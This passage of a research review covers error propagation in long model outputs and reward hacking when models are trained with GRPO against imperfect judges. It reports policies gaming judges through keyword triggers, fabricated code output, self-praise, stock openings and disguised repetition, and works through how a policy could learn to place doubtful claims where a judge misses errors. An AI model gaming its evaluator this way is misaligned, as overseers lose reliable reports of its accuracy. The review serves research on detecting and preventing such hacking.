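In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and selected 111 answers in which the model made a factual error and then based another claim on it. When they corrected the first error and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Replacing the first error with a different wrong fact prevented later errors about as often as replacing it with the correct one, so the effect of the correction is weaker evidence than it seems that the first error caused the others. No later error appeared in 54.6% of answers after the correct fact and 60.8% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked directly, the models gave only 2 of the 111 correct answers, so their later errors rarely supported a mistake they could have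 identified.

Part of the fall is probably due to how the answers were selected. Sadi and colleagues chose answers in which the model had elaborated on an error, so almost any change that made it write a new continuation would have reduced the errors in some of them. The continuations were also short, with a median of under 30 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that are pages apart.

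Tasks with only one correct output, such as multiplying two matrices, provide better evidence for propagation. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on such tasks and found them more accurate early in their output than late. In one task, the model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement (A with T, C with G, and vice versa). The researchers added or corrected errors in what the model had already written, then had it produce the next item again. More errors in the earlier output made the next item more likely to be wrong, and adding errors hurt accuracy more than correcting them helped. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also found, in a model that received no further training, that a response's own errors lead to more errors. The effect was stronger in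 larger models.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues changed a single sentence, while Amit and colleagues varied the share of errors across all the earlier output. The DNA task also repeats one operation, so a model may treat its earlier output as an example of how to continue, whereas the facts in a biography have less in common with each other.

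Runs of errors are weaker evidence that one wrong answer causes the next. Ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. But half of their topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and a model that knows little about a topic will get several questions wrong even if no answer affects the next.

#### A longer text to work from

To test the effect of length itself, Zhao and colleagues asked for a section on a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. They varied the length of the first section and checked only the second. Precision in the career section stayed near 92.5% whether the first section had about 100 words or more than 400, so they rejected length itself as the explanation.

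Amit and colleagues found an effect of length in the DNA task after accounting for earlier errors, but 95% of the drop came within the first 67 or so items. An effect that levels off so early can't explain why errors would keep becoming more common over several pages.

Length might matter more in summaries, where the model must keep referring to the source. Yang and colleagues examined attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each part of the text. In Llama, the final sentence of a summary had nearly four times the attention weight of the first or middle sentence, while in Mistral the three were similar. They suggest that models with a late drop rely increasingly on their own text instead of the source. This is a correlation in two models, and they did not test whether changing the attention changes the errors.

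#### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, with 200 words on each of two topics. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model wrote on two topics. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

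They conclude that the decline occurs mainly because the model runs out of reliable facts. That is the best-supported explanation for these biographies, although they tested only GPT-4o, on responses of no more than 500 words, and could not observe its knowledge directly.

An experiment with image descriptions supports the same conclusion. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied three large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take images as well as text, and recorded where in each response the model mentioned objects that weren't in the image. In one condition they cropped the image to about a third of its area. In another they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. The invented objects appeared earlier after either change, and earlier still when more description was added. In each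 case the model had less left to describe, so it probably ran out of real objects sooner.

Summaries are harder to explain in this way, because a long source still contains plenty of facts. Human-written news summaries dipped in the middle but recovered towards the end, so the drop is not simply a feature of summaries. Yang and colleagues cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.0 by having Llama summarise a document in pieces and then merge the results. This suggests that the difficulty is in writing a long summary directly from a long source.

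### Comparing a model before and after training

Late errors in a trained model's output are not evidence of reward hacking. Even an increase in late errors is weak evidence, because training often makes responses longer. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700.

A small example shows how length alone can add errors. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each of its first 10 claims, 10% on each of the next 10, and 15% on every claim after that. Training lengthens its responses from 20 claims to 40 and changes nothing else.

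| | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in the whole response | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected errors in the second half | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Error rate in the second half | 10% | 15% |
| Expected errors in the first 20 claims | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The number of errors in the second half triples, although the model is no more likely than before to get any given claim wrong. Even at a constant error rate of 10%, the number would double from one to two.

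A fair comparison of the model before and after training needs the same prompts, responses of similar length, and a claim-by-claim check to locate every error. The prompts must match because models make more errors on obscure subjects. Researchers could match length by asking both versions for the same number of words, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by collecting many responses to each prompt and comparing those of similar length.

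Dividing responses into fifths does not solve the length problem. Yang and colleagues also tested LongWriter, a version of Llama trained to produce long texts, partly on preference pairs. Its drop in the last fifth was 6.5 points, compared with 10.3 for the ordinary model. This smaller drop may not mean that the training reduced late errors, because LongWriter's summaries averaged 3,291 words, against 834 for the ordinary model. Its last fifth therefore began after about 2,600 words, long after a typical summary by the ordinary model had ended.

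Something other than the judge used in training also has to find the errors, or the count will leave out the ones that judge missed. Checking each claim separately against outside evidence avoids much of this problem, because the checker doesn't have to find the claim in a long text. The checker does need enough context to identify what "he" or "the film" refers to. Otherwise it may reject true claims, especially in parts of a response that rely heavily on earlier text.

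Comparisons of overall accuracy are easier to find. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training with GRPO and a reward that included factual accuracy raised precision by an average of 23.1 points on six benchmarks, and the responses contained 23% more factual statements. So training can make responses more detailed and more accurate, but we can't tell from average precision whether the remaining errors are in the same places as before.

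## How training can turn a missed error into a habit

Even before training against a new judge, many policies make more errors in some parts of a long response than in others. Training can add to these errors if the judge misses them and the responses that contain them score well. This takes several steps, any of which can fail.

### How an update reinforces a missed error

The responses in a GRPO group differ partly by chance. One may give a false date in its opening, another may give it halfway through, and others may leave it out. Suppose four responses would each score 0.60 without the date. The judge adds 0.05 for including a date and subtracts 0.20 if it detects that the date is false.

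| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 0.60 | +0.33 |
| False date in the opening, caught | 0.45 | −1.67 |
| False date in the middle, missed | 0.65 | +1.00 |
| No date | 0.60 | +0.33 |

The response with the missed error has the highest score, so the update reinforces it most strongly, including its false sentence. The update strongly discourages the response with the same false sentence in the opening. It also reinforces the two responses without the date, but less. If this happened on many prompts, the policy could learn to put doubtful claims in the middle of its responses.

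There is some evidence for each step separately. *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that error positions vary, using a language model to locate the first error in 200 incorrect answers by Qwen2.5-7B. On mathematical questions, 20% of first errors fell in the first quarter of the answer, 23% in the second, 24% in the third and 33% in the last. But these were answers to many different questions, and GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same question. The model that located the errors may also have systematically missed some kinds of error.

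A judge's misses can depend on an error's position, as Huang and colleagues found with planted errors, but judges also accept wrong answers for other reasons. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes an example from a training run, in which the policy had to work out a city's population. The correct figure is 12,000. The policy calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, overlooked a doubling and arrived at 1,550. The judge scored this answer 0.68, when 0.24 was enough for acceptance. Before training, the policy had given two wrong answers to the same question, and the judge had accepted one and rejected the other. In a GRPO group, that difference would reinforce the accepted wrong answer at the expense of the rejected one.

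Length can also weaken the penalty for errors that the judge does catch. The original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so an advantage of −1.67 comes to about −0.0017 per token in a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.0002 in one of 8,000. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO, its incorrect responses grew longer while its correct ones stayed about the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes this to the division by length together with the equal treatment of all tokens. Some newer variants drop the division, as Gupta and Joshi explain in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring.

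### When a doubtful claim pays

The policy often can't tell which of its claims are false. Suppose that 30% of its claims on some subject are false, and that the judge catches a false claim with probability d. With the same rewards as before, the expected effect of adding one such claim is

0.05 − 0.3 × d × 0.2.

| Detection rate (d) | Average doubtful claim | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
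|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.010 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 90% | −0.004 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| 40% | +0.026 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 20% | +0.038 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

If the judge caught every error, adding the claim would lower the score by 0.01 on average. Adding it still lowers the score slightly when the judge catches 90% of errors, but raises the score by 0.026 when the judge catches 40%. The break-even detection rate is about 83%. If the judge catches 90% of errors in the opening and 40% in the middle, a policy would therefore gain by leaving doubtful claims out of the opening and adding them in the middle, even though they would lower the score in either place if every error were counted.

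This could happen without the policy inserting errors deliberately. Even at 40% detection, a true claim earns 0.05 and a false one loses 0.03 on average, so a policy that can tell them apart still scores higher by telling the truth. Including a claim it could recognise as false raises its expected reward only when detection falls below 25%. In this example, training against a moderately weak judge mostly encourages the policy to guess, and it makes errors because some of its guesses are wrong.

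### What could stop the habit from forming

The policy may not vary its responses enough. Biographies usually open with a date of birth, so if every response in a group puts it first, GRPO has no alternative position to reinforce, even if the judge is much worse at catching errors in the middle.

Even when positions vary, the signal may be faint. In the example, the same doubtful claim scores 0.03 higher in the middle than in the opening. If the rest of the response shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 90 responses with the claim in each position for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 360. Training runs produce far more responses than that, but for many different prompts and with different claims. The policy would therefore have to learn something general, such as being less careful in the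 middle, which is probably harder than learning to repeat a phrase.

The judge's misses may also be random. Suppose a judge accepts wrong responses with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, regardless of anything else about them. The expected reward of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b.

A judge that accepts half of all wrong responses and never rejects a correct one has a J of 0.5. Its signal is half as strong as a perfect judge's but pushes the policy in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or reverse it. There are exceptions, including one model that collapsed when a random 30% of its rewards were wrong.

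Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums with decimals, where a program can check every answer. They added known errors to the program's verdicts and used the altered verdicts to train two models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Error added to the verdicts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
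| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two keywords had different effects because the policies wrote different things alongside them. Policies trained with the "Certainly" rule put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum properly. Those trained with the "python" rule wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average true advantage of the responses that contain a trigger. Frequent triggers held back progress when they tended to accompany correct answers and caused a collapse when they tended to accompany wrong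 ones.

Two of their further tests suggest that a positional weakness may be hard to exploit. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with correct verdicts. A judge that misses 60% of the errors in the middle of a response is closer to this unreliable rule than to one that always applies. However, the harm from the "Certainly" rule shrank but didn't disappear as the rule became less reliable.

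The team also had the judge accept wrong answers whenever the response length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, the judge never accepted more than 30% of incorrect answers, so the policies had only limited success in hitting the range. They did better when the range was wide or close to the usual response length. The position of an error, like length, depends on how the whole response is laid out. If policies learn to exploit position as they do length, which nobody seems to have tested, a policy would most easily exploit a blind spot where it already tends to make errors.

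### Why the KL brake works differently on long responses

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a penalty on it affects long responses differently from short ones. If training shifts the policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), the total divergence is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 80 over 8,000. Best-of-64 selection produces a divergence of about 3.2 nats at any length, because it only chooses among 64 finished responses.

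The over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues depend on d, the square root of this divergence. The same drift per token gives a d of 3.2 at 1,000 tokens and 8.9 at 8,000, so we can't infer where the peak would be for a long report from a peak they measured on short answers.

The total KL divergence also doesn't show where in the response the policy has changed. Raising the probability of one false sentence from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty adds about 6.9 nats, less than a tenth of the 80 nats from a slight drift in every token. If developers average the penalty over 8,000 tokens, the sentence adds less than 0.001 nats per token. A KL penalty can therefore limit general drift and still allow a few bad habits. Best-of-64 is more limited, since it can only select errors that the starting model made in 64 attempts.

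### Training against biases that researchers chose

Exploitation is hard to study with ordinary judges because researchers rarely know everything a judge gets wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge. They released their system, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in June 2026.

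CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the response against a rubric, and the other only checks whether the response has a particular feature. The policy trains on the combined reward:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score serves as the reference reward, so the team could see whether the policy was improving its responses or collecting the bonus.

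Wang and colleagues tested four biases:

- lexical: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in one dataset and a "feel free" closing in the other
- tone: polite or reassuring closing phrases
- self-praise: statements that the response is good or meets the requirements
- format: a rigid three-part structure

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. They added one bias at a time, and both judges used Qwen3.5-27B.

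Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The team dated its onset to the step at which the proxy reward had diverged from the clean score and the shortcut had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common onset step. The ranges below cover all 12 combinations.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
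|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The benchmark for the VerInstruct models was IFBench, another test of following instructions. Training without a bias raised the starting model's score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench, and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All six biased runs scored lower than training without a bias, but the lexical and tone runs on HealthBench still ended slightly above the starting model.

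#### How quickly the policy found and used each bias

Wang and colleagues call a bias discoverable if hacking begins early. They explain the differences in timing with the odds ratio in the table, which they calculated from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in responses with a good clean score than in the rest, so ordinary training reinforces it along with good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to adopt it.

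Within each dataset, hacking appeared earlier for biases with higher ratios. The pattern is less consistent across datasets, where hacking began at step 116 for the bias with the highest ratio (1.09), later than for those with ratios of 0.91 and 1.02. Six runs are also too few to establish the relationship. Hacking did not appear with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, and the team suspects that the policy produced those features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

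Exploitability is how fast the shortcut spreads after onset. The shortcut spread quickly in every run except the one with the format bias. The team then prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, and it succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical bias, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. A larger bonus did not make the format shortcut spread faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The bonus did affect onset. On HealthBench, the lexical shortcut began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

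None of the biases concerned position. Self-praise and "feel free" often came at the end of a response, but the judge rewarded the words wherever they appeared, so applying the results to positional blind spots takes some inference. A policy might find such a blind spot early if detailed responses score well and also contain more doubtful claims in the middle, because ordinary training would then reinforce both. But a missed error only avoids a penalty, and only some of the time, whereas CHERRL gives a large and fairly dependable bonus for something the policy can easily produce.

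The clean score also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is close enough to measure the effect of a 0.5 bonus, but the clean judge could still miss many false claims in a long report.

#### An agent that looks for the onset

The same team built a detection agent that searches training logs for signs of reward hacking. The agent sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or the chosen bias. It compares responses from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and counts how often the shortcut appears at the steps in between to narrow down when it began.

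The better of the detection agent's two versions found hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs, and in the VerInstruct format run it was 82 steps late but still within the reference range. Its errors totalled 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general-purpose coding agents. A simpler monitor, which checked a few responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed hacking in three of the six runs. The detection agent cost about 5 cents per run.

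All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent's method suits shortcuts that leave a visible pattern. The agent can count how often "empower" appears, but false claims in the middle of a report may have no words in common. It would need to check the claims to notice a rise in such errors.

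### Why accuracy doesn't predict which weakness a policy exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) later suggested a more direct way to predict which weakness a policy will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, they multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and call the result exposure. If 4% of responses have the pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 responses will reward the pattern about six times.

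Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems against judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses, counting all 14 patterns of empty answer), so the researchers added them to its earlier training data at different rates.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. But that pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. Wang and colleagues suspected that their policy missed two biases because the features were rare, and these results support that explanation.

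All 12 runs used hard problems. When few responses in a group earn a reward, each one that does gets a larger advantage, and the advantage for an accepted empty answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. To spread, a pattern also has to do better than the policy's other responses. In one run, the judge accepted a pattern only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary responses (30% versus 26%), and the pattern didn't spread.

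If exposure works the same way in long responses, missed factual errors could become habits more easily than a lone "{", because policies already make such errors often. But a long response with one missed error may score only slightly higher than competing responses without it, so its advantage may be small even if the judge nearly always misses the error. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and their policy's empty answers were very different from long reports.

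Their results also show that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited that model in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one did so on 13%.

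Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more broadly. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. They used each model in turn as the reference and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement its policy achieved, according to the reference model. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

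The correlations seem too large to call this relationship weak, as the paper does. Still, policies trained against judges of similar accuracy sometimes differed a lot in quality. The choice of responses in the accuracy test also mattered. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones, probably because training soon moves the policy into that range. Flipping labels at random may also understate the problem, because real judges can consistently miss the same kinds of error, a pattern that random flips would not create.

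A judge's accuracy can also change during training because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. An accuracy score from a fixed benchmark may therefore be out of date before training ends.

### When the reward rises and correctness falls

In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin published *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a theory of training against a judge that wrongly accepts some responses. (In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check accepts or rejects each response.) They assume that the judge stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct response.

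Let p be the share of responses that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses are accepted. For example, if p is 80% and q is 25%, 60% of responses are correct. If p rises to 90% and q to 40%, only 54% are correct, even though the average reward has risen.

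To explain why q grows, Moya and colleagues compare the changes to the policy that would make each kind of response more likely. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions of change that favour correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen in long-form writing if added detail makes a response more likely to satisfy the judge but also introduces errors that the judge misses. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors can therefore help produce more accepted errors, although a sufficiently negative first term can outweigh this effect.

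The theory treats each response as either right or wrong and assumes perfectly smooth training. A 5,000-token report with one false sentence doesn't fit neatly in either category, so the formulas are more useful for explaining how hacking grows than for predicting it in long responses.

#### Using audits to correct the training

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show whether any accepted responses are wrong, because the prompts, responses and rewards would be the same either way. The proof covers only methods that have no outside information about correctness, so it doesn't contradict the success of the detection agent, which is a language model with its own knowledge of what a good response looks like.

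Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses, which means finding out whether they are really correct. The simplest correction makes the audited errors less likely, but it can also make correct responses less likely, since both depend on the same model weights. The team therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If g is the direction that raises acceptance and h the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, the training step subtracts a multiple of

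h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.

Every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so if acceptance does not fall while accepted errors do, accepted correct responses must increase. This works only if the audits cover enough of the errors and the correction is stronger than the incentive to make them.

The team tested the method on a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The judge checked only the last two of the 12 digits in the answer. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of responses, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. With the correction and a full audit, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses still left 95.2% correct, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. The simpler correction did just as well by the end (98.4% with full auditing) but took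 longer.

Egashira and colleagues had similar success with occasional correct verdicts. Using the fully accurate checker at one training step in ten mostly repaired the damage from rules that had only held back progress. With the "python" rule, preventing a collapse took correct verdicts at every second step. Both experiments used tasks in which checking an answer is trivial. An audit of a long report would have to check its claims one by one, and it would not help if the auditor missed the same errors as the judge.

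### The closest thing to a test of position

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on long responses against a judge with a known positional weakness and then recorded where the errors fall. The digit task comes closest. Its judge was blind to the first ten digits, and by the end of training almost every answer had an error in those digits and a correct final pair.

However, this doesn't show that the policy discovered where the judge was weak. Every prompt included a hint with the last two digits correct and at least one earlier digit wrong, and the team had trained the model to copy such hints before GRPO began. By then, 39% of its responses already contained errors that the judge missed, and GRPO made such responses much more common. The design also determined where the errors appeared, since the judge rejected any answer with a mistake in the last two digits. Stronger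 evidence would come from a policy that had no hint to copy and whose errors moved when researchers changed which digits the judge checked.

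## What policies learned from single-score reward models: length, padding and repetition

The most common habit policies learn from ordinary reward models is writing longer answers. Longer answers may also be better, so greater length alone is not evidence of reward hacking. Researchers had to compare answers of the same length to find out how much of a higher score came from factors other than length.

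### How much of the gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human preferences between answers. Stack has technical questions with preferences based on users' upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both replies and was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful in one of them.

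The team grouped answers from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens. They measured how much the average reward had risen within each group, then averaged these rises, giving more weight to groups with more answers. The result is the gain in reward that remains when length stays about the same.

| Dataset | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of total |
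|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain, because training lengthened answers so much that few were as short as those from before. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length to 120 tokens, the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by writing more.

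Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

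The annotators may have favoured long answers, but this can't explain the whole effect. When the team took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than the length-trained policies' answers, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the length-trained policies did better. A policy that pads its answers with repetition moves far from its starting model, so the penalty pushes it to add description instead. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies' win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although the rate on Stack hardly changed.

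The preference data only slightly favour longer answers, which were preferred in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, their scores had average correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The models learned little from most of the pairs. In the few they predicted confidently, they mostly favoured the longer answer, and many of those predictions were wrong.

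Attempts to correct this had mixed results. Changes to the PPO stage made answers shorter than standard training did, but still longer than the starting model's. A direct penalty on length stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation remained after balancing. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat those from standard training in 57% of comparisons.

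### Taking length out of the score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict which response people prefer. An additional loss separates them:

loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation within a batch of responses. Minimising this loss makes r_L follow length closely and removes the correlation between r_Q and length. The team then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

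The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias remained, as the new reward model chose the preferred response only 45.4% of the time when that response was the shorter of the two, up from 39.3%.

The team tested whether policies improved by comparing responses of similar average length, so that a judge's bias toward long answers would not decide the result. At 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated policies trained with *ODIN* higher than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length penalty. Eight college students who rated a sample of the responses agreed.

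The more recent *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also lists length among the patterns that policies exploit, along with markdown formatting and emojis. Its method uses the policy's internal states to update the reward model throughout training, so that the scores keep up with changes in the responses. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. After a correction for length, the gains were 2.9 to 6.1 points, so part of the improvement may have come from longer answers.

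These updates use no new human labels. In each group of responses, the method trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. If the highest-scoring response contains a false claim that the reward model missed, the update reinforces the mistake. The method may keep a reward model from becoming outdated, but it cannot find errors that the reward model missed.

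### Training a policy to write 14,000 tokens

That study limited chat responses to 512 tokens, and most answers in the older experiments were shorter. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy on outputs of up to 14,000 tokens, and is one of the few detailed accounts of reinforcement learning on very long text.

They started from Qwen2.5-32B and continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO on writing requests from real users. The policy first wrote a plan and then the text itself. Three scores guided the training:

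- A length score compared the text with a target range. Another language model, QwQ-32B, estimated the range for each request.
- A writing score came from a classifier reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human preferences. It was meant to reflect fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- A format score checked that the output had one plan and one answer, and penalised repetition.

The length score was 1 inside the target range. Outside it, the score was

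- length / L_lower for a text that was too short
- (L_max − length) / (L_max − L_upper) for a text that was too long.

For a 3,000-word essay, the range was 2,700 to 3,300 words. If L_max is 12,000 words, an essay 1,350 words below that range scores 0.50, while one 1,350 words above it scores 0.84. A policy whose output length is hard to predict therefore scores better by aiming for a longer essay.

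Each score produced its own advantage within the group, and the update used the average of the three. This kept a score with a larger scale from dominating. It also meant that the writing score supplied only a third of the signal, and that a policy could gain on length by filling space. Wu and colleagues expected this and included the repetition penalty because a policy can easily reach a target length with nearly identical paragraphs. They used no KL penalty, so the policy was not penalised for moving far from its starting model. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty seemed to keep a reward for length from producing empty padding.

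#### What improved

The main test, Arena-Write, contains 100 writing requests. A judge compares the policy's text with texts by six other models, and the results become an Elo rating, where a higher number means more wins. The finished policy reached 1,447, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B, both at 1,343. A version without the extra pretraining reached 1,221, and one that also skipped the plan reached 668. The same models reached 964 to 971 when trained on example texts instead of rewards.

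The judge on Arena-Write was Qwen2.5-72B, the model on which the writing reward model was built. The two were trained differently, but they may well make the same errors. If both overrate a certain style or overlook the same contradictions, the policy's rating can rise along with its reward while the texts get no better. The other main benchmark, WritingBench, also used a judge from the Qwen2.5 family, although its developers had fine-tuned that judge on human ratings.

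Wu and colleagues also ran more independent checks. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's texts with those of six leading models on about 200 requests, and the policy's win rate was above 62% against each. Human annotators also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though with more ties. Blind spots shared by Qwen models would not easily explain these results on their own. But these checks were on the finished policy, while the ratings during training came from the Qwen judge. If the texts had been better at step 100 than at step 150 in some way that Qwen models don't detect, the published curves would not show it.

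#### What the policy exploited

Wu and colleagues report three kinds of reward hacking.

Some texts began with stock openings such as "Early morning...", which reliably scored well with the writing reward model. Others reached the target length without new content by repeating passages with small changes that got past checks for overlapping sentences and phrases. The policy also inserted sophisticated-sounding words where they added nothing, because the reward model was mildly biased towards them.

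The team strengthened the repetition checks, which made the most common hacks much rarer but did not eliminate them. The paper gives no counts for any of the three hacks, so we can't tell how many texts they affected or how quickly they spread during training.

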